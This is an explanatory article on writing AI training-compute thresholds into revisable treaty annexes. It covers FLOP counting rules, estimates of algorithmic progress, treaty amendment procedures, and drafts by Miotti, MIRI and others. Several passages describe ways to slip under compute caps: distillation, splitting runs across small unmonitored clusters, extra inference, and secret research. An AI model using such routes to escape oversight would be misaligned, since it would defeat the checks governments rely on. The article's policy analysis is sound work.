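# Placing AI training compute thresholds in a revisable treaty annex

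## Compute thresholds, treaty annexes and ways to change them

A compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train an AI model above which a legal rule applies, such as a duty to tell a government about the model or a ban on training it. The European Union and several US authorities have written such thresholds into law since 2023, and most proposals for an international AI treaty rely on one. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep changing what a given amount of computation can produce, so a threshold that picks out the most capable models in one year may cover too many or too few models a few years later.

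A national regulator can often deal with this by issuing a new rule. A treaty is harder to change, because international law normally binds a state only to what it has accepted. Treaty drafters have long put technical details of this kind in an annex, a separate part of the treaty that can have its own, simpler procedure for change.

### What the threshold counts

During training, a developer runs large amounts of data through a model and adjusts the model's internal values, called parameters, to improve its output. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) this takes, where each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros, or 10^26, which is ten times as much.

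A compute threshold limits the total FLOP used in training. This total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the measure of speed that chip makers use to advertise their products. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP per second would be the car's speed.

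A developer can estimate the total before training starts. For the transformer, the model design behind most chatbots, a rule of thumb is about six FLOP per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat below the EU's threshold of 10^25. An outsider can estimate the same total by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed used in training, and the training time. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

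*The Role of Compute Thresholds* found no agreed standard for which computation to include in the total. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training (the long first phase on broad data) and leave out test runs and later refinements. The EU's AI Act counts more, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and the generation of artificial training data. Two states that applied the same number with different counting rules would in effect have different limits, so a treaty annex would need to set both the counting rule and the number.

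### Why regulators use it

One reason is that developers can estimate compute while they are still planning a training run, so a regulator can act on the estimate before the run begins. Tests of a model's capabilities can't be run until the model exists.

Training compute also roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute increases, a pattern they call scaling laws. The link to practical skills is looser. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recounts that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way the tests are scored. Either way, a regulator who knows only a model's training compute can judge its general level fairly well but its particular abilities poorly. A high threshold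 also excludes universities and small companies, because training runs near the frontier cost millions of dollars.

For a treaty, outside verification probably matters most. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, quote an earlier description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable": large computing sites are hard to hide, governments can deny chips to a user, and they can count the chips. According to *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint comment piece by researchers who argue that a global pause is feasible, going significantly beyond current frontier models would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. The piece concedes that nobody may be able to detect a small model being trained on a single computer.

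That concession affects where a treaty can set its threshold. The ten thousand chips in the example above would need over nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP, but about four minutes to reach 10^21, the lowest limit in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed. A single chip of that kind would reach 10^21 in a month. Such a low limit would be very hard to police by looking for large sites, so inspectors would have to track the chips themselves.

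Critics object that compute is a poor proxy for danger. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another model and gets strong capabilities with a fraction of the FLOP. They argue that any FLOP threshold will miss some risky models and burden some harmless ones, and that developers may train right up to the threshold and stop. These are fair objections to treating the threshold as a measure of risk, but they are weaker against the use that *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends, in which crossing the threshold triggers a closer look and the law provides a way to update it.

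### Reporting thresholds and bans

A single law can attach mild consequences to crossing one threshold and severe consequences to crossing another. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe an example, the US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese technology companies, which has been in effect since January 2025. Investors must notify the Treasury of certain transactions that involve AI systems above 10^23 FLOP. The rule prohibits certain transactions above 10^25 FLOP, and the prohibition starts at 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological sequence data.

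Treaty proposals tend to be stricter than domestic law. The EU's AI Act imposes duties such as reporting above a general threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, did so above 10^26. Scholefield and colleagues compare treaty proposals whose controls start between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. Some of these proposals add a second or third threshold, above which training is restricted to an international laboratory or banned.

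The harm from an outdated threshold depends on whether it triggers reporting or a ban. If a reporting threshold is too low, governments receive paperwork about harmless models; if it is too high, they miss some dangerous ones. A ban threshold that is too low stops useful work, and one that is too high permits the training the treaty was meant to prevent. States will probably guard the power to change a ban threshold much more closely than the power to change a reporting threshold.

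### How a state becomes bound

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. A minister or diplomat signs the text, and the state later ratifies it by obtaining whatever approval its constitution requires and then notifying the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. Signing obliges the state only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out the general rules on treaties. The treaty itself binds the state only after the state has ratified it and enough others have done so for it to enter into force.

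The domestic approval process differs from country to country. In July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The standing committee of China's legislature approved it in November (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). Russia accepted it by a government decree that also required the foreign ministry to notify China (Vesti.ru, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026). The US Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to consent to a treaty.

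All this can take years. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council members. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, which the EU had made twenty months after the opening. Procedure explains part of the delay, but Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian account of it, suggests that governments are also wary of what would follow entry into force, when the convention's conference of the parties would start work.

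A conference of the parties is the regular meeting of all states bound by a treaty, and it has whatever powers the treaty gives it. Under the Council of Europe convention, it would interpret the text and monitor how states apply it, but it would not have the powers of a court. Other conferences can change binding rules, which are often in an annex. An annex is usually as binding as the main text but is amended by a different procedure. For example, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species lists the protected species in appendices. Its conference can add a species by a two-thirds vote, and 90 days later the listing binds every party that has not entered a reservation against it.

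Where a treaty has no special amendment procedure, Article 40 of the Vienna Convention applies, and an amendment binds only the states that accept it. Suppose a treaty bans training above 10^25 FLOP and an amendment lowers the limit to 10^24. States A and B ratify the amendment and state C does not. The lower limit then applies between A and B, while the old one still applies between C and each of them. Some treaties can work when their parties have different obligations, but a compute limit probably could not, since developers could move their training to C, and A and B would have little reason to restrict training while C allowed larger runs.

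### Five ways to change a number

Article 40 is a fallback, however. It applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides", and treaties have provided otherwise in several ways. From slowest to fastest, the main ones are:

- Ratified amendment: the change binds only the states that accept it through their own constitutional procedures. Example: the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added a family of refrigerant gases to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.
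- Tacit acceptance: the change takes effect on a set date unless enough states object before then. Example: technical updates to the SOLAS convention on safety at sea.
- Adjustment by majority: the parties vote, and the result binds all of them without new ratification, including those that voted against. Example: tighter phase-out dates for chemicals that the Montreal Protocol already controls.
- Indexing: the number follows a published measure by formula. Example: the limits on airlines' liability in the 1999 Montreal Convention on air transport, which follow inflation.
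- Provisional change by a technical body: expert staff set a new number at once, and it applies until the states confirm or reverse it. Example, though only a near one, because the body consists of states: the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs can place a substance under provisional control before it takes a final decision.

This ranking by speed is approximate. An index that changes every five years is slower than a conference that votes every year, and the speed of tacit acceptance depends on the length of the objection period.

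The further down the list a procedure is, the less say each state has over any particular number. With a ratified amendment, each state decides whether to ratify every new threshold. With the other four procedures, a state consents once, when it ratifies the treaty, and that consent covers later numbers. This is arguably real consent, since the state knew the procedure when it joined and can usually withdraw. But a parliament that approved a ban at 10^26 FLOP has not debated a ban at 10^24, which would reach many more companies. The central tension in any revisable threshold is that a faster procedure keeps the number current by binding states to changes they have not individually accepted.

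Some of the researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues cite want a threshold revised every couple of months, which is faster than any ratification process could manage. But where every state must agree to a change, a single state can block it. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that in November 2026 nearly 100 states wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and the meeting settled for more talks, with 2028 as the target.

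### No binding threshold in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no binding treaty on the public record contains a compute threshold. All compute thresholds with legal force are in domestic or EU law.

The Council of Europe convention would not change this if it entered into force. It contains no FLOP figure and takes what CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) calls a risk-based approach. On ratifying, the EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act, which does have a compute threshold. But that threshold remains EU law, and the EU can change it without the other parties' agreement.

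The Shanghai agreement, which 38 states have signed, has a different purpose. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) lists the new organisation's tasks as exchanging experience and technology, coordinating national strategies, and carrying out joint research and education projects. It does not list limits on training. Klerk.ru gives 26 November 2026 as the agreement's effective date, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, and it is unclear whether the agreement itself is in force.

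Other initiatives are not binding. In September 2026 leaders from 20 countries and the EU called on the UN to consider a body that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed, and the thresholds would concern what a system can do. The two countries agreed that month on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. After their leaders met again in November, the US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither step limits training. At the same November gathering, President Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist"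 regulation of the technology, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. A treaty that let other states lower an American training limit by majority vote would face that objection.

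## Why a fixed compute threshold goes out of date

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date because of two trends, which are reasons to adjust it in opposite directions. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. They also use more compute each year, so more models cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that a compute threshold must come down as training methods improve. The reason is clearest for a ban. Suppose a dangerous model takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train today, and better methods cut that to a third within a year. A ban on training above 10^25 FLOP stops the model today, but next year a developer can train it legally with about 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

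The pressure to raise a fixed threshold comes from cheaper hardware and, above all, from bigger budgets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that compute per dollar grows about 1.3× a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives 1.5×. At those rates, the cost of a training run of a given size would fall tenfold in roughly six to nine years. Spending has risen much faster than prices have fallen. *From AGI to ASI* finds that the compute in the largest runs has grown about 4× a year over the last decade, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth at about 5× a year and says the largest runs probably exceed 10^26 FLOP. A developer whose biggest run today is 10^24 FLOP will pass 10^25 in about 17 months if it keeps up with 5× annual growth. A law that uses 10^25 FLOP to pick out a few leading models will soon cover many unremarkable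 ones, and their developers will have a fair case for a higher number.

Two treaties could both start with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and need opposite corrections. The parties to a treaty meant to stop a fixed level of capability would divide the threshold by 3 each year, while the parties to one meant to single out the frontier would multiply it by 4. The thresholds would be 12 times apart after one year and 144 times apart after two. An annex therefore needs to state what its threshold is for. Otherwise, one state could ask to lower it and another to raise it, both on the basis of correct facts.

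Even among bans, the purpose affects when the threshold can be raised. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that employs Barnett, has drafted an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. The aim is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk. MIRI contrasts this with the aim of preventing anyone from ever training a model better than those that already exist, which someone worried about job losses might prefer. If the world learned that somewhat larger models were safe, the threshold could rise under MIRI's aim but not under the other.

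### How fast a ban threshold would have to fall

If the purpose is to stop a fixed level of capability, the correction follows a simple formula:

T(t) = T0 / g^t

T0 is the threshold at the start, t is the time in years, and g is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year. If g is 3, developers need a third as much compute each year as the year before to get the same result, so the threshold must fall at the same rate. The table starts from 10^24 FLOP and uses three published values of g.

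| Yearly gain g | Threshold after one year | Time for the threshold to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 7.6 months |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.6 months |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.0 months |

The last column also shows how often the parties would have to meet. If they accept a threshold up to twice as high as it should be, a yearly conference is too infrequent even at g = 3.

A threshold also starts to go out of date before the treaty enters into force. MIRI expects an agreement like its own to take one to two years to come into effect. At g = 3, a run of 10^24 FLOP in two years would match a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. That is more than the compute MIRI estimates was used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model near the frontier (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP).

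At the high end of the range, lowering the compute threshold is no longer enough. MIRI calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the cluster size at which its draft would start monitoring, would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. After a year at g = 60, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in 12 days. The parties could lower the threshold to match, but they would also have to find clusters that small, and MIRI doubts that this can be done reliably.

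### Where the estimates of g come from

Other estimates start from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which uses over 200 language model results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard text collections. It estimates that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months makes g about 2.8, usually rounded to 3.

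*Algorithmic progress in language models* uses a scaling law in which a model's prediction error equals E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. The researchers fit the remaining constants to the results. They then let each parameter and unit of data count for more each calendar year, and look for the yearly increase that fits best.

This method assumes that all laboratories have equally good techniques at any given date. Anson Ho, the lead author, has since called that assumption clearly false in an Epoch AI newsletter post, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He reports a critic's argument that the true rate could be up to nine times slower, and gives a wider interval of 1.5× to 64× a year, based on updated data.

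Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6×. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, tend to become too easy within a year or two, so the researchers merged 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k log F + b

where k measures how much capability extra compute buys and b measures the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Among the leading models Δb was 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168, which gives a factor of about 6.

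Most of the uncertainty is in k. Estimating it requires several models of different sizes built to the same recipe, and enough data existed for only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The estimates are 5× a year for the first Llama family, 4× for Llama 2, and 20× for Llama 3.1. The researchers could not explain the difference. With statistical error included, the range is 1× to 50×.

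MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. It measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each score on a widely used index, the paper finds the least compute any model had used to reach it and tracks how that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across score levels was 16× a year. An average that gave some levels more weight, based on the author's judgement, was about 60×.

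The data behind these figures are thin. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports rates for single score levels that range from about 2× to 30,000× a year, and one reader objected that this spread showed the method was unreliable. When the author reran the analysis without two models that the reader suspected of distorting it, the average dropped to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The reader still thought the method overstated progress, but agreed that 3× was too low an estimate of catch-up progress. The author expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

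Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because later developers can train on the output of existing models. MIRI's draft would let people keep using models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP before the agreement, so developers below the limit could learn from them. The catch-up rate therefore seems the right choice of g for capabilities those models already have. A lower g may be more realistic if the ban is meant to prevent capabilities that no model has yet reached, because developers would have no model to copy.

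### Whether the gains depend on scale

Both studies by Ho and colleagues assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, but recent experiments cast doubt on this. If the 2024 estimate is right, training methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of that gain by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and published estimates for others added less than another tenfold gain.

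Much of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help large runs more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, to reach one level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the total gain since 2012 is 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a tiny run of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period might be only 20×.

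Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, also found slow progress at small scale. They took a representative training recipe and a public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, and measured a gain of 1.57× a year. Better data contributed more than three times as much as better model design. They expect some design improvements to matter more in larger runs but suspect that careful data selection matters less, so it is hard to tell whether the gain would be higher or lower at larger scale.

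*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to older models still described newer ones well, but in mathematics the newer models kept beating it. A fixed number of FLOP may therefore continue to indicate the same level of ability for some skills but not for others.

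None of this establishes the rate at the compute levels a treaty would regulate. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments stop at about 10^18 FLOP and Patel and Han's at 10^19, while the lowest limit in the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed is 10^21.

A treaty could also change g. Gundlach and colleagues point out that if many gains appear only in ever larger runs, a cap on compute would slow efficiency gains too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the extreme case, in which better algorithms stop helping once they outrun the available compute. But the same paper offers another explanation of the evidence: developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. Under a cap, they would presumably look for methods that suit small runs, and g below the threshold might then rise. Past data can't show which would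 happen, because the field has never worked under a cap.

### An index without an agreed input

Indexing would spare the parties a vote on each new threshold, but only if they agreed on g. The central estimates above run from 1.57 to 60. If the threshold starts at 10^24 FLOP, the lowest estimate reduces it to 6.4 × 10^23 after one year and the highest to 1.7 × 10^22, a factor of 38 apart. After two years, the results differ by a factor of more than 1,000. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a narrower range of 2× to 6×, but the resulting thresholds still differ by a factor of 3 after one year and 9 after two.

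States would have good reason to fight over the choice. A government with a large AI industry could cite Patel and Han, while one that wanted a strict limit could cite MIRI, and both figures would have a real source. Experts could not easily settle the matter. Ho's best guess is 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, and he says it might change from one day to the next. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into a rate equivalent to about 2.5× a year, but the main estimate concerns the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it. Sources disagreed about this rate by a factor of ten, more than about any other input to Tadepalli's model of AI progress.

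Naming an official source for g would not be enough either, because the value depends on what the source compares. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes this problem in earlier work on image recognition. Old methods can reach an easy level of performance with a bit more compute, which makes progress look small, but they might need an enormous amount to reach a hard level, which makes progress look huge. The baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues show that one series of modern models improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but not at all against standard transformers.

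An indexing clause would therefore have to specify the benchmark, the score, the baseline method and the size of the training run. Benchmarks go out of date within a few years, so the parties would also need a procedure for revising the index. They could avoid the measurement problem by agreeing to cut the threshold by a fixed fraction each year, such as half, but that fraction would be a political bargain, and they would still need a way to correct it.

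### What a new number cannot fix

A training threshold may not count all the compute that makes a model capable. Reasoning models, for example, work through a problem at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to such models improved capability about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, though the models cost more to run. Part of the improvement comes from further training after the main run, for which MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. Part also comes from inference, the computation a model performs each time someone uses it, which limits on training don't cover.

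Inference is harder to police than training. According to Barnett, a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If longer inference could make a legally trained model dangerous, governments might have to monitor how people use chips as well as how they train models. The problem would be smaller if dangerous amounts of inference needed large clusters, because inspectors would already be watching those.

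Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another model (its teacher), can also put capable models below the threshold. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. To cover such a model, the parties would have to cut the threshold more than thirtyfold, which would also cover every ordinary model of the same size. They could instead count the teacher's compute towards the student's total, but then a harmless small model would exceed the threshold if it had learned from a large one.

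Developers might also split a run across many small clusters, each below the size that inspectors monitor. Barnett suggests limiting the memory or the size of unmonitored clusters. A lower FLOP limit would not help, because inspectors would still not see the run.

Finally, a developer can keep improving an old model in stages, so the rules for counting compute must define when the result becomes a new model. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, set that point at 3 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

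Chips can perform more operations per second when they calculate with shorter numbers, such as 16-bit (FP16) instead of 32-bit. Miotti's 2023 treaty draft counts 32-bit operations, and without a conversion rule it is unclear how much a 16-bit training run would add to the total. MIRI's 2025 draft counts FP16-equivalent operations or total operations, whichever is higher, so a developer should not be able to lower the count by switching to shorter numbers. Future techniques may require a different measure altogether, as happened with export controls on computers, so the power to revise an annex should probably cover the threshold's unit as well as its value.

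### Compute as a first filter

These weaknesses have led some researchers to question compute thresholds themselves. MIRI concedes that compute is only loosely linked to capability, that the effect of compute used after pre-training is uncertain, and that the counting rules are ambiguous, citing a 2024 critique by Hooker on each point. Heim and Koessler (2024) and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defend compute thresholds, but only as a first filter before a closer look.

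That defence works well for a reporting threshold, where a false alarm only creates some paperwork. A ban has no second stage, because nobody can test whether a model is dangerous if it is never trained. MIRI accepts this drawback because a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it has been trained.

In its draft, MIRI also tries to make the threshold last longer by restricting research that would make AI more capable. Under its proposed monitoring, training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only algorithms that existed before the agreement. If these restrictions held, g would stay close to 1 and the threshold would rarely need to change. But a state could break them in secret, and the threshold would then go out of date without the other parties knowing. Barnett expects secret research to be hard to rule out, because a state that keeps inspectors away from its military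 data centres may also keep them away from its classified AI programmes.

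## Draft AI treaties that rely on yearly reviews or expert bodies

Without an agreed estimate of g, the threshold can't be indexed, so someone has to set each new one. Many AI treaties drafted since 2023 assign that task to either a yearly meeting of states or a body of experts. In both cases, drafters still have to settle where in the treaty the threshold appears, who may change it and by what vote, how soon a new threshold binds the parties, and which threshold applies if they can't agree.

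### A yearly review with no voting rule

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, drafts the full text of a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, with two compute thresholds. Above the Moratorium Threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP, states must prohibit anyone from developing, using or possessing a model, for civilian or military purposes. Above the Danger Threshold, initially 10^21 FLOP, developers and users must show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and information security rules. Both numbers are in Article II, among the treaty's general obligations, and the draft has no annex.

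Under Article III, the parties meet in Geneva one year after the treaty enters into force, and at least once a year after that, to review the Moratorium Threshold. The article includes an acknowledgement that both thresholds are imperfect and "will be updated over time", but it does not identify who updates them. It contains no voting rule, no date on which a new number takes effect, and no procedure for a meeting that ends without agreement. Article X adds only that the parties will "discuss possible changes" to both thresholds at a yearly review conference.

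The final articles do not include an amendment clause, which could have filled the gap. They cover dispute settlement, signature, ratification, entry into force, withdrawal and the official languages. The default rule in Article 40 of the Vienna Convention would therefore apply, so a new threshold would bind only the states that accepted it.

The parties could perhaps get around this if they all supported a new number in Geneva and treated their decision as a later agreement about how to interpret or apply the treaty. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires such agreements to be taken into account when interpreting a treaty, and the parties could point out that Article II of the draft describes its numbers as starting values. But a single objection would prevent such an agreement, and a developer could still challenge a ban that rested only on a conference decision.

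The omission is a little surprising, because Miotti lists the Chemical Weapons Convention among the draft's models, and that convention has a quick procedure for technical changes to its annexes. A change recommended by its executive council is approved unless a state party objects within 90 days, in which case the question goes to the full conference. A similar clause would suit a compute threshold. Miotti presents the text as a template, so later drafters could add such a clause.

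Without such a clause, even a correct revision would be out of date when it took effect. Suppose the first conference assumes that g is 3 and correctly cuts the Moratorium Threshold from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. If the parties take two years to ratify the change, the right threshold on the day it takes effect is 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and the new limit is nine times too high. The conference could choose a threshold for the date the change takes effect, but it would have to guess how long ratification would take.

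Other parts of the draft reduce the damage from an outdated compute threshold. Article II also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however much compute they took to train, though inspectors can't be sure in advance which training run will produce such a model. Article XI lets any state regulate models below the thresholds, so a state can adopt a lower limit at home without waiting for the others, though it risks losing developers to other states.

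Changing a threshold can also affect other provisions. The draft defines "advanced hardware" as chips that can be used to build models above the Danger Threshold, and it requires states to report large concentrations of it. If the parties lowered the Danger Threshold, they would also widen the duty to report chips, perhaps without meaning to. An annex should probably list every provision that depends on its threshold.

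### An agency that states have yet to create

Article VI of the draft assigns an international agency the task of adjusting both thresholds. The parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create this agency, and they could negotiate for years without breaching that promise. Until they created it, the yearly conference would be the only forum for revising the thresholds.

Even once the agency existed, its powers would be uncertain, because Article VI leaves open whether its adjustments would bind states directly or need the conference's approval. The conference would also keep discussing changes, so the two bodies could favour different numbers, and the draft has no rule on which would prevail. The negotiators could settle this in the agreement that founds the agency, but states would presumably have to ratify that agreement too.

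The agency would also research how to control very powerful AI, and it could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that such systems could be built and deployed safely. It would therefore judge the safety of a technology it was working on. A companion policy paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), recommends the same cap of 10^24 FLOP, which it estimates is roughly the size of ChatGPT. It also proposes a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would enforce the cap and be the only organisation allowed to train above it.

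If MAGIC could also adjust the cap, it would have a stake in every revision, because a lower cap would extend its monopoly and a higher one would shrink it. But it would probably know more than anyone else about what large training runs can produce, so a treaty could reasonably let it advise on the cap while states or a separate body decided.

### Several thresholds and one direction

The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), a 2023 proposal by Tolga Bilge, includes a similar laboratory but caps its training compute. According to Scholefield and colleagues, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody, including the laboratory, could develop them above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The treaty would also establish an international commission. Scholefield and colleagues do not report who could change the two limits, or how.

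The parties to a treaty with two limits need to revise both. The TAISC's upper limit is 250 times its lower one. If both stayed fixed, then after about five years at g = 3, or about three at g = 6, an ordinary developer training just below the lower limit could match a model that was originally forbidden even to the laboratory. In Miotti's draft, the upper limit is 1,000 times the lower one. After a little over six years at g = 3, models below the Danger Threshold, which the treaty leaves largely unregulated, could be as capable as the ones it first banned. Yet Article III requires the parties to review only the Moratorium Threshold.

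Some proposals also assume that thresholds will only fall. *Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter, calls for global compute thresholds with "a procedure to lower these over time", but does not describe the procedure. A treaty could make a ban threshold easy to lower and hard to raise, which would allow quick action when delay is most dangerous. But if a conference overestimated g and cut the threshold too far, it would have to use the slower procedure to raise it again.

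The longer a treaty is meant to last, the more its revision procedure matters. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti, Bilge and two co-authors, would begin with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Even if g were 1.57× a year, the lowest central estimate in the previous section, the compute needed for a given capability would fall more than 8,000-fold in that time. The metric might also have to change. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and co-authors prefer training compute to the number of parameters because it is easier to monitor, and that they leave measures based on training data for future work.

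### Keeping the number out of the treaty

Some proposals avoid putting a fixed number in the treaty. Cass-Beggs and others, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, describe thresholds in words. An international laboratory would develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety measures existed. These descriptions do not go out of date as algorithms improve, but somebody has to judge whether each planned model exceeds either level. States could end up arguing about every large training run, when they might have argued about a number only once a year.

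That proposal is for a framework convention, a broad treaty that states fill in later through more detailed agreements called protocols. A threshold could go into a protocol, but states normally have to ratify each protocol, so this would save time only if the protocol had its own procedure for changing the number.

Trager and others would use trade to enforce AI standards. An international organisation would certify that states met its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The organisation could presumably revise a compute threshold as it would any other standard, and states would adopt the new threshold to keep their access to markets. This could be much faster than ratification, but it would work only if other states needed access to the certified states' markets.

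Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, would leave the choice and revision of the threshold to AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test advanced models. The institutes would also decide how to count compute and could add other measures. Models above the threshold would have to pass audits. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's announcement of the proposal, *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, the aim is to pause AI when the institutes find that its risks have become unacceptable.

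The main gain is expertise, because the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, so their staff have seen what new training methods can produce. If developers shifted more of their compute to a stage of training that the rules did not count, the institutes would probably notice early and could change the counting rule themselves. It also helps that crossing the threshold leads first to an audit rather than a ban. But the institutes would also decide when a model's development had to pause, which is as severe as a ban while the pause lasts.

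Scholefield and colleagues cite Kristina Fort's argument that safety institutes could write technical standards faster than the established international bodies, even if others might see the institutes as less legitimate. States would probably care more about legitimacy when the standard is a compute threshold that determines which of their companies face outside audits.

### Legal force and disagreement between institutes

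Safety institutes generally belong to national governments. A joint decision by several of them would bind states under international law only if the treaty gave it that effect, and the proposal does not specify whether it would. The proposal makes states responsible for enforcement, including pauses, which suggests they would have to apply whatever threshold the institutes chose. It could also mean that the institutes only advise, and each government is free to accept or reject a new threshold.

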